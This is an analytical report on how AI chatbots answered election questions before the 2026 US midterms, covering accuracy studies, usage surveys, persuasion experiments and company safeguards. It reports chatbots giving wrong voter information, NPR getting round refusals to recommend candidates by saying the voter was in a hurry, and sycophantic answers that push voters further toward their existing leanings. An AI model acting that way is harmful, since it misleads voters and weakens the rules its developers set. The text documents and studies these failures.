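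IFPG has since released its final report. In December, *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms* (Gardner and Chambers, 2026) gave a total of 312,734 answers and just over 3 million citations. The announcement refers to "extensive problems" but gives no error rate, so the October sample still provides the best available figure.

### Who is on the ballot?

The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search. It chose them because they are free and easy to access, according to CyberScoop. In the first round, in September and October 2025, 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained an error. The center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the researchers found no errors in the second round, in January and February 2026.

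That improvement is hard to interpret. The first round asked three questions in six states, and the second asked a longer list in three states, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. The group's press release cites nearly 1,000 answers; the exact total is 899, including 402 from the second round. At least 79 of those 402 were nine-word lists of links, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions. These lists contained almost nothing that a grader could mark as false. Finding no errors in the other 320 or so answers, which could have contained text, is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1 percent.

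Incomplete answers were a bigger problem. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9 percent of the time, and Google's summaries did so 44.4 percent of the time. These percentages are consistent with 16 of 18 answers for ChatGPT and 4 of 9 for Google, so the samples are small. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting filings, accounted for much of the omission. A list that was incomplete in February may have been complete by November, when the ballots were final.

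A Washington Post test suggests that final ballots did not solve the problem. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, asked six popular chatbots to list every race and candidate for an address in every US county. They collected more than 3,000 guides, roughly one per county and 500 per chatbot. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race for a Missouri address. Claude listed two candidates for state office in Wyoming as opponents for the US Senate. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed Representative Steny Hoyer as facing a Republican challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January.

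The reporters checked whether each guide named the right congressional district, since every voter has a House race. Of every 100 guides, about 41 named the right district, about 11 named the wrong one, and 48 named none. The error rate among guides that named a district was therefore 22 percent. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually named no district.

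Voters are better off getting no district from a chatbot than a wrong one, as long as the chatbot also links to the state's official lookup tool. Many guides included such a link or a warning, often below several hundred words of confidently worded, partly incorrect text.

### Answers in Spanish

All six models in the ISD study did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 percent to 55 percent. About two-thirds of that drop came from answers that were correct but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline, an accepted form of ID or the option of a provisional ballot. The rest came from outdated or wrong answers, which rose from 12 to 18 percent.

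One of the largest gaps between English and Spanish answers was on one of the simplest questions, whether people in a given state can vote by mail. The models gave a full answer 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in Spanish. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so the gap was not simply due to shorter answers. Literal translation caused some errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

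IFPG also found that, for four questions about voting in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32 percent of the Spanish answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent of the English answers. When the Spanish answers did cite official sources, only 15 percent of those links went to a page in Spanish, so a Spanish speaker would often have to read English to check the answer.

States and counties could fix part of this by publishing more of their rules in Spanish. But missing pages don't seem to be the whole explanation, because in the ISD results GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points on the same questions where Gemini lost more than 20.

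### Fraud claims, propaganda and advice on whom to vote for

The models did much better when a question contained a false claim. ISD's five leading questions for each state assumed, for example, that voting machines were easy to hack or that noncitizens were voting in large numbers. The models rejected the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and most of the rest were noncommittal. Muse Spark took no position in 22 percent of its English answers, and Gemini took none in 18 percent.

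ISD used an AI model to grade these answers and checked a 5 percent sample, about 30 answers, by hand. That sample is large enough to support the overall result but not small differences between models. De la Fuente and colleagues say their finding agrees with other research, and cite work by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, on whether AI reduces or worsens election disinformation.

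Models were better at rejecting specific claims about past elections than at rejecting vaguer worries. Five of the six models failed to rebut a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Journalists have checked famous fraud claims many times, so a chatbot can find and repeat their work. A rumor that starts in one county on the weekend before the vote has no such coverage, and ISD did not ask about one.

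NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, came closer to testing new claims. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but that readers should be more cautious with some of the AI summaries in search engines. Many people read those summaries without choosing to consult an AI.

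The day before the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reported that NPR had also tested whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. The test used five chatbots, several New York races and three imagined voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots declined at first, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), but NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the voter was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who fit their views, but no chatbot gave one to the independent.

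Grok, for example, said it would not tell the voter whom to vote for, then answered the follow-up with a "simple, quick list". Tim Chambers, who runs Dewey Digital, says the IFPG team calls such answers "leaky refusals". The Princeton audit found almost no outright recommendations, but it did not include follow-up questions after ChatGPT refused. The Observatory seems to send each question on its fixed list only once, so it would also record the refusal and miss the answer that followed.

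Whether these lists were a failure is debatable. If a voter says that abortion rights matter most and asks which candidates support them, naming those candidates is a factual answer. The stronger criticism is that the chatbots were inconsistent, since they first told the voter they would not do it.

### Where did the answers come from?

The sources chatbots cited depended heavily on the question. When ISD asked ordinary questions about voting, 60 percent of the 9,757 citations went to government websites and about 25 percent to civic nonprofits. When it asked leading questions about fraud, 40 percent of citations went to news outlets. States United asked about both procedures and candidates, and found that 41.5 percent of citations went to state and local government, 23.6 percent to nonprofits, 15 percent to news outlets and 12.3 percent to Wikipedia. Most of the Wikipedia links came from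 answers about candidates, in which ChatGPT typically cited Wikipedia five or six times and hardly ever linked to the state's official candidate list.

IFPG's questions were mostly about races, and the chatbots it tested relied more on the press. Local and regional news made up 17 percent of all citations, national news 10.8 percent, social media 6 percent and campaign websites 4.6 percent. By October the chatbots were citing social media, especially Instagram, much less, and they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. When asked who was winning, all seven products commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket, where users bet on the result.

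The mix of sources changed again when IFPG asked about attacks on a candidate. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, while local news rose to 31 percent and partisan outlets rose to 8.3 percent. These questions covered only attacks on Democrats, in ten races, so it is unclear whether chatbots would cite a similar mix when asked about attacks on Republicans.

More citations did not mean better answers in the ISD study. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but GPT-5.5 cited about three sources per answer, 95 percent of them from government, while Gemini cited nearly nine, only 38 percent of them from government. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten were complete.

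A cited source also may not support the answer. States United mentions a study that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026, which found that between 37 and 56 percent of Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, made claims that the cited pages did not back up. The study used general questions rather than election questions, but nothing about an election question makes this kind of mistake less likely.

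Sometimes the source itself was wrong. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the false voter guides to websites that appeared to be AI-generated. One small site had placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and corrected the page. Another site that the chatbots cited often, the Ballot Brief, is also made largely with AI tools, though its founder says it draws on official sources.

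ISD's questions would not have exposed this weakness. A state publishes one set of rules for registering to vote, on a page that search engines rank highly. But few official pages list every race for a particular address in plain text, because voters normally get that list by typing their address into a form. Chatbots may be turning to small voter-guide sites because those sites put the same information on ordinary web pages.

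States United considers a referral to the official state website the most useful thing a chatbot can offer. ChatGPT included one in 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google in 55.6 percent of its written summaries. For the question about the nearest polling place, the figures rose to 88 and 100 percent, presumably because a chatbot can offer little else without the voter's address. After Google switched to bare links, States United scored it at 0 percent. That is too harsh, because those lists averaged at least 1.6 links to state government sites, although they no longer included text telling voters which link to trust.

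### What the companies said

Anthropic had the most to explain, since Claude did badly in the IFPG, ISD and Post tests. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told NPR that IFPG had collected some of its data through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that Claude's answers were similar through the API and on the web, but it based this on an internal comparison.

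The objection is reasonable, and ISD raises it about its own study, which used an API for every model except Muse Spark. Jennifer Wang and colleagues found that API and app results differed little on average but a lot on some tests. Anthropic had also arranged for official voting information to appear in Claude's app, which an API test could miss. But GPT-5.5, which ISD also tested through an API, scored 89 percent. In the reply the Post published, Anthropic listed its safeguards and did not dispute the errors.

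Meta made a similar objection in 2024, after the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson led a test of five models: GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Mistral and Meta's Llama 2. Half of the answers were inaccurate and more than a third were incomplete or harmful, according to Fast Company. Meta said the testers should not have used Llama 2, because it was a model for developers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that when Meta tried the same questions in Meta AI, its consumer product, most answers sent people to official sources. ISD's test was therefore fairer to Meta, because its analysts typed their questions into Meta AI by hand, but Meta AI still had the lowest score in English.

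The AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), the full report on that test, describes spectacular falsehoods as less of a concern than "hundreds of small mistakes" that might make voting seem too complicated to bother with. The 2026 errors fit that description quite well, since most concerned a deadline, a form or a witness.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that NPR's test of voting advice "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in a sample from late September, users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude. Both points concern how often voters see such a list, but neither addresses the concern of Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, who told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

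Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. The Post's reporters thought ChatGPT's answers also changed after they contacted OpenAI. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Google said that AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data, but this did not help the voter in Maryland. SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not respond to either news organization.

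### Why do the failure rates range from 0 to 90 percent?

The 90 percent figure comes from Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots' answers on news and public affairs. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other topics. On elections, the answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent had at least one factual error, and Grok did worst.

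An answer counted as a failure if it failed any of the three checks, so the overall failure rate can be much higher than the rate for any single check. For example, if 36 percent of answers failed on accuracy, 60 percent on bias and 60 percent on sources, all independently, only about 10 percent would pass all three (0.64 × 0.4 × 0.4). In Forum AI's actual results, at least 54 percent of election answers must have failed on bias or sources without containing a factual error. Whether that is alarming depends on how strictly the graders judged bias and sources, and people disagree about what makes an answer biased or a source unsuitable.

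It is more useful to compare the tests on a single measure, the share of answers that stated something wrong or outdated:

| Test | What it asked about | Headline failure rate | What the headline counts | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting questions and candidates in 3 states | 0% | Factual errors | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections in the news | 90% | Errors, bias or poor sources | 36% |
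| ISD, June 2026 | Voting rules in 10 states, in English | 29% | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 12% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | How to vote, in places with close races | 13.9% | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Washington Post, published October 2026 | The congressional district of an address | 22% | Wrong, among guides that named a district | 11% |

On this measure, three of the five tests fall between 11 and 14 percent. Some of that closeness is luck, since naming a district and explaining a signature deadline are different tasks. But the results suggest that "about one answer in eight" is a better rough guide for practical voting questions in mid to late 2026 than any of the more dramatic figures.

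The difficulty of the questions explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. States United asked when the general election was, which has one well-known answer. ISD looked for places where the rules had just changed. Forum AI's questions about the news probably produced longer answers, which have more chances to include an error. If an answer makes 11 separate claims, each with a 96 percent chance of being right, it will contain at least one error 36 percent of the time.

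Local questions seem to be harder still. In this year's Scottish election, the British think tank Demos found misinformation in 34 percent of AI answers about three real constituencies, including invented scandals and wrong election dates, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Anchor Change suggests that AI companies may have given Scotland a lower priority than the US midterms. If so, they may also have given a low priority to American school board and county races, which none of the five tests in the table focused on.

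News reports sometimes blurred these differences. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, described the Post's result as a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but 48 percent is the share of guides that named no district. A summary of *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) mentioned Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and described nearly a third of "their" voting answers as incomplete or outdated. That figure appears to be ISD's average of 29 percent across six models. The average for the three named in the summary was about 21 percent, and the figure for ChatGPT's model was 11 percent.

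Results also depend on which version of a chatbot is tested. ISD and States United tested free versions, which is right for a study of ordinary voters, but subscribers often get a stronger model. Free versions also change quickly. By early December, the companies behind five of ISD's six models had released newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder. ISD's ranking of those companies is therefore out of date, although some voters were probably still using the older models on election day.

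A newer model would not necessarily have given the right deadline for Arizona. The legislature had replaced the usual rule only for the elections of 2024 to 2026, so a chatbot had to find the temporary law and apply it instead of the permanent one. The old rule is due to return after 2026, and the five models' answer will then be correct again.

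## How many voters ask chatbots about elections, and can the answers change votes?

A chatbot's wrong answer about a deadline can only keep someone from voting if that person asks about it, and most Americans didn't ask chatbots about the midterms. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8 percent of US adults, or roughly 20 million people, were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. The Pew Research Center survey behind that figure ended 16 days before the vote, so it misses anyone who first turned to a chatbot after that, such as while filling out a ballot.

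Other surveys gave much higher numbers. The Algorithms+Elections Project put the range at 8 to 40 percent, "depending on how you ask". The 40 percent figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

### Why the surveys disagree

In May, Change Research asked registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates running in 2026. Fifteen percent were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, and 58 percent were very unlikely to, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

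The polling company Verasight found wider use when it asked a broader question. Its *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked people why they used chatbots to learn about politics, and let them choose several reasons or say they never did. About 56 percent said never, and the other 44 percent gave at least one reason.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | People questioned | Subject of the question | Result |
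|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | March 6–16 | 1,000 adults | Reasons for using chatbots to learn about politics | 44% gave a reason |
| Caucus AI and Change Research | May 5–10 | 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters | Likely use of a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Van Green, for Pew | October 12–18 | 5,273 adults | Current use of chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

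Chance can't explain the gap between 8 and 15 percent, because Pew's margin of error was only 1.5 points. Change Research asked about plans, and someone who was "somewhat likely" in May to consult a chatbot may never have done so. Registered voters also have more reason to look up candidates than adults in general. Change Research recruited respondents through digital ads and text messages, and people who answer a poll after clicking on an ad may be keener on new technology than Pew's randomly selected panel.

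Verasight's question covers all of politics, so a person who once asked ChatGPT about tariffs would count. Its wording also presupposes that respondents use chatbots this way, which may nudge them into choosing a reason. Thirty-five percent of adults aged 65 and over gave a reason. In the Change Research poll, only 8 percent of voters over 65 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

The 40 percent figure is hard to accept as a measure of chatbot use for election information. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey, found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots and 13 percent used them to get news. If 40 percent of adults had asked chatbots about elections, that would be about four in five chatbot users, and about three times the share of adults who got news from chatbots. Chatbot use may have grown since February, but Pew still put it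 at about half of adults in October.

The Algorithms+Elections Project describes the 40 percent as adults who "have used AI for election-related information". Read literally, that would include someone who asked about the 2024 election or used an AI product other than a chatbot. A question as broad as Verasight's could easily produce that figure. About one in ten seems a reasonable guess for the share of adults who deliberately asked a chatbot about the midterms. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts the range in recent surveys at 10 to 15 percent.

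Some of these percentages describe all adults, while others describe only chatbot users. In Pew's October survey, the same group made up 8 percent of all adults and 15 percent of chatbot users, so the two polls' "15 percent" figures measure different things. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of chatbot users search for information with them, but Pew's figure was 42 percent of all adults, or 86 percent of users.

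### Answers that people didn't ask for

Many more people see AI-written text in search results, without opening a chatbot. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reported that 77 percent of adults see these summaries at least sometimes, up from 65 percent in Pew's 2025 survey.

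One in five UK adults reported using a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about this year's elections there, according to Anchor Change. That is higher than Pew's 8 percent, probably partly because the question included AI search services, though the countries and elections also differ.

None of these numbers measures how many Americans read an AI summary about the midterms. By February, Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions, at least in private browsing mode, so people who often saw them when searching for recipes may rarely have seen one when searching for a Senate race.

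*How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026), a Pew report on a survey taken after the vote, found that 90 percent of people had heard about the results, and that most had looked for the information instead of just happening to see it. This at least means that many people were searching for election news, whatever tools they used.

### What voters ask for

The people who told Pew that they used chatbots for election information mostly wanted to know about candidates. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the details:

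- 76 percent looked for candidates' positions
- 71 percent checked something they had heard or read elsewhere
- 65 percent looked for information about candidates' lives and careers
- 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for
- 40 percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail

These percentages come from 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. By these figures, about 3 percent of all adults asked a chatbot how to choose a candidate, and a similar share asked about voting rules. The 2026 accuracy tests that concentrated on voting procedures therefore covered a topic people ask chatbots about less often than candidates.

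*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined questions from real conversations with Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5 and 18 percent were political, depending on the dataset. Factual questions, such as when the election was, were far more common than requests for a judgment, such as whom to vote for.

This is consistent with Pew's finding because Pew counted people rather than questions. A voter who asks ten questions about candidates' records and one about whom to choose would be in Pew's 40 percent, but would add ten factual questions and one request for a judgment to Nagler's count.

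The voters reporters interviewed tended to ask for help with a long ballot. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor, recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) that he uploaded it and asked Claude which candidates fit his values. After narrowing the governor's race to Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, he asked about strategy and chose Becerra. He finished the whole ballot in less than half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore checked some of Claude's links before voting and estimated that his research took one hour instead of 20.

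Chris Johnson, a Georgia Republican with libertarian views, was less comfortable with it. ChatGPT at first resisted telling him which candidate was the most libertarian. When he asked it to go by voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson said afterwards that he "felt a bit lazy" and wasn't sure everything had been correct.

All of these were primaries. In a general election, many voters can choose by party, but that doesn't help them choose between two Democrats or two Republicans. Down-ballot races also get less news coverage, which is one reason voters gave NPR for using chatbots. A chatbot's answer probably matters most in contests like these, where voters have little other information. However, the interviewees were willing to talk about using AI and may be more enthusiastic about it than most.

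### The persuasion experiments

In December 2025, Berinsky, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that tested more directly whether a chatbot can change a vote. Participants talked to chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 citizens of voting age each talked with either a pro-Trump or a pro-Harris bot.

Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds* that the Harris bot persuaded about one participant in 21 to change their vote and the Trump bot about one in 35. The average was about one in 25, which Wilkins, citing The Washington Post, says is more than a typical television ad achieves. One participant called Harris "fishy" before the conversation and described her as trustworthy afterwards.

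These figures measure whom people said they would vote for, not how they voted. Some people would also change their answer if asked twice. Using two bots that argue for opposing candidates helps, because undecided people should waver about equally in both groups. If only the group that talked to the pro-Harris bot moves toward Harris, the bot is probably the cause.

The evidence for a difference between the bots is weaker than the headline suggests. One in 21 is 4.8 percent and one in 35 is 2.9 percent, a gap of 1.9 points. With about 1,000 people per bot, the margin of error on that gap would be about 1.7 points. If the rates cover only participants who didn't already support the bot's candidate, the groups were smaller and chance could explain the whole gap. The two rates are therefore stronger evidence that both bots persuaded some people than that a chatbot can win support for Harris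 more easily than for Trump.

A companion study to the *Nature* experiments, published in *Science*, examined what makes chatbots persuasive. Wilkins, who covers the two projects together, reports that the bots were most persuasive when they presented a long list of claims. Storytelling and empathy, which human canvassers use to win people over, worked much less well for the bots. "The more info you give people, the more they change their minds," said David Rand, a co-author.

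False claims persuaded participants just as well as true ones, even though voters who respond to information seem to be thinking about it. Participants had no easy way to tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, and a longer list of claims can contain more mistakes. An operator who wanted only to win would therefore have little reason to check the bot's facts.

### From the experiment to an ordinary conversation

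The researchers instructed their chatbots to persuade and recruited people to talk to them. By contrast, a voter who asks ChatGPT about a Senate race is using a product from a company that says it aims for neutrality. That voter can stop reading at any point, and may have asked only for the election date.

Berinsky raised this "delivery problem" in the comment quoted by MIT Political Science. A campaign could build a persuasive bot, but it would have to get voters to talk to it. The voters worth persuading may be especially hard to reach. In the Change Research poll, only 9 percent of voters who were undecided about the congressional election expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15 percent of those backing Democrats and 17 percent of those backing Republicans. Undecided voters were also less likely to use the other sources in the poll.

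Caucus AI argues that there are enough chatbot users to decide close races. For a rough estimate, suppose all of Pew's 8 percent had conversations as persuasive as those with the Harris bot, and all the chatbots pushed for the same party. One in 21 of those people would switch, or about 0.4 percent of adults. Each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, so the margin would change by about 0.8 points, which could change the result of a very close race.

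If half of the conversations favored each party, and they worked as well as the Harris and Trump bots did, the switches would mostly cancel out and the margin would move by about 0.15 points. To have a large effect on an election, chatbots would therefore have to lean the same way as well as be persuasive. Rand warns about that case, in which AI companies "put a thumb on the scale". The personalized slant that the Princeton team measured in ChatGPT was tiny by comparison. It moved answers toward the user's own party, which is more likely to harden a preference than to reverse it.

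The experiments might still understate the effect of ordinary chatbot use. Nearly every American had an opinion of Donald Trump by 2024, but voters should be easier to sway about a state legislative candidate they don't know. Regular users may also return to the same chatbot many times before voting and trust it more than one they use in an experiment. But someone persuaded in early October still has a month to hear the other side.

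Chatbots also list claims without being told to persuade, because ordinary answers about a candidate's record take that form. The list tends to be longer for a candidate with a longer record or more press coverage. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies AI persuasion, told the New York Times that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. In response, some campaigns have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

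NPR reported that Adam Johnson, a voter in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked where the Senate candidates stood on immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions of the Republican, Senator Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and declined to assume that she held standard Democratic views.

That was careful, but it left Johnson knowing much more about one candidate than the other. The longer list may not have helped Capito, because Johnson leans left on immigration and most of the list concerned stricter enforcement. A longer list probably helps a candidate when the reader likes what is on it.

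Johnson had also told ChatGPT his politics in detail. He usually votes for Republicans, but not for those in the Make America Great Again movement. He described the chatbot as "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select points that push people further in the direction they already lean. They would then leave more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

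If Batista is right, a study that only counts people who switch sides will miss much of chatbots' effect on voters. To detect those effects, researchers would have to measure how sure voters are of their choice, and how much they know, before and after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

### Do chatbots leave voters better informed?

In Pew's February survey, 58 percent of chatbot users thought chatbots made them better informed, and 10 percent thought chatbots made them less informed. These are users' own impressions, and someone who has just read a confidently worded wrong answer can feel informed too.

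Velez says chatbots should be compared with what voters would otherwise do, and few would spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, he would have recommended an ordinary web search over a chatbot, but he thinks chatbots have become increasingly accurate. He would prefer one that relied on a verified database of candidates and platforms instead of the whole internet.

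*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before they collected the data. People who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings toward supporters of the other party.

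The last result is encouraging, because critics often worry that chatbots will divide people further. But it is much easier for people to say they intend to vote than to vote, and they can trust a guide without learning anything from it. The participants also used the chatbot as part of a study. Stanford Impact Labs notes that voter guides can raise participation, but that people who know little about politics are the least likely to use them. A chatbot guide could have the same trouble reaching these people.

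### The Maryland trial

A randomized trial planned for the 2026 midterms in Montgomery County, Maryland, will test knowledge more directly. Cody Buntain and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia lead the trial. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* (Voter Information from Official Local Election Trusted Sources) describes its design and the chatbot it uses.

The chatbot draws on pages from the state and county election boards. The team splits those pages into short passages and converts each one into an embedding. When a voter asks a question, the software finds the seven passages closest in meaning and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which writes the reply. Other software then removes links that aren't on an approved list. If the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, the system sends the question to a person.

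Before the election, the team planned to have one AI model pose as voters and another score the replies for accuracy, with researchers reviewing the replies that scored low. They would compare VIOLETS with GPT-4o mini on its own to see whether the official passages made a difference. They also planned to check the replies against the election boards' answers to common questions.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assign residents to use the chatbot, search official election information without it, or answer unrelated questions. They expect the chatbot to increase knowledge of election procedures, trust in local officials and political engagement, and to reduce belief in election conspiracies.

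The search group is the most valuable part of the design. Suppose the average score on a quiz about voting rules were 50 percent in the unrelated-questions group, 65 percent in the search group and 67 percent in the chatbot group. Without the search group, researchers would attribute a 17-point gain to the chatbot, even though 15 of those points came from reading official information. In that case, a county could get most of the benefit by improving its website.

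Trust is a less clear measure of success than knowledge, because more trust is welcome only where the county runs its elections well, and the trial can't show whether it does. A chatbot that quotes only election officials should be good at correcting a false rumor about them, but it would struggle to explain a justified complaint.

VIOLETS' sources also cover only how to vote, not what candidates believe, and the team treats requests for endorsements and party comparisons as things the chatbot must handle safely. That is sensible for a tool built on government information, since an election board can't advise people whom to choose. But among people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information, nearly twice as many looked for candidates' positions as asked about registration, polling places or mail voting. Even if VIOLETS clearly succeeded in Montgomery County, that would not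 show whether chatbots help people understand the candidates.

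## What did AI companies do before the midterms, and what would regular monitoring add?

Like the VIOLETS team, several AI companies used official information to try to improve their chatbots' answers about voting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got it from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting rules, dates and locations from state and local governments.

When someone asks about registration, polling places or election dates on Claude's website, a banner points to TurboVote, Democracy Works' site for voters, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The banner doesn't change Claude's answer, so a voter could see a wrong deadline beside a link to the right one. Democracy Works warns in *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) that people rarely click on source links after reading an AI summary.

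OpenAI and Google put election data into their AI answers. Google announced in September that AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app would show official deadlines and polling places, along with live results from the Associated Press (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

### How election data gets into ChatGPT

Before each year begins, Democracy Works' researchers list the known election dates in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. They start with election office websites for rules and deadlines, and contact officials when a website is unclear. They also consult state laws and local council minutes. They then check each fact against other government sources where those exist, as Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data* explains.

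The data include voting locations, ID requirements and ballot information. According to Democracy Works (2026), they cover elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, so a voter in a village of 2,000 could look up the Senate election but perhaps not the village council election. The staff monitor changes through election day, when an emergency might force a polling place to move or stay open late.

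OpenAI announced the partnership in May. On October 20, two weeks before the vote, an update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported that the integration was live in the US in all languages, with links to official sources. The update gives no start date. If the integration began around October 20, it came too late to help new voters register in states such as Texas, where registration closes 30 days before an election.

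The integration probably made ChatGPT more accurate on basic procedures, but it's hard to know by how much. In ISD's June test, OpenAI's model already gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time in English. Democracy Works' descriptions of its data don't mention deadlines for fixing a mismatched signature, the rule that most models got wrong for Arizona. Like VIOLETS, the integration covers how to vote but not what candidates believe.

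Sharing a supplier also means that if Democracy Works got a deadline wrong, ChatGPT, Google's products and the site Claude's banner links to could all repeat the mistake. Agreement among chatbots would then be even weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### What Meta, Microsoft and xAI did

Meta (2026) promised measures for its social networks: voting reminders on Facebook and Instagram, links to state websites in Facebook's search results, labels on AI-generated images, and a block on new political ads in the final week. The statement doesn't cover how Meta AI answers election questions, although Meta's model had the lowest English score in ISD's test.

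In June, Bernard (2026) compared the companies' plans in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* and found no updated election statement from Microsoft and no clear election policy at xAI. On an undated page, Microsoft describes using Bing, LinkedIn and Xbox to help people register to vote and find voting information, but that is not a plan for Copilot.

Grok had changed under outside pressure before. In August 2024, five secretaries of state complained that it had given false ballot deadlines, and X then added a line sending users to Vote.gov (Fortune, 2024). Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates, but it refused at first in NPR's test, published the day before the vote. Either xAI changed Grok between the two tests or the testers asked in different ways.

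None of the companies' 2026 election statements contains a clear rule for how a chatbot should respond when a voter asks whom to vote for. OpenAI bans the use of its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, but this restricts campaigns and doesn't cover the advice ChatGPT gives an individual voter.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closest. It lists traits that Anthropic has trained into its models, including discussing controversial topics "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". The post also says Claude should avoid *unsolicited* political opinions, which leaves room for solicited ones. Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, had asked for advice when Claude told her to vote for Karen Bass, so the answer conflicts with the first statement but not the second.

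### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. For example, the neutral question about the southern border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

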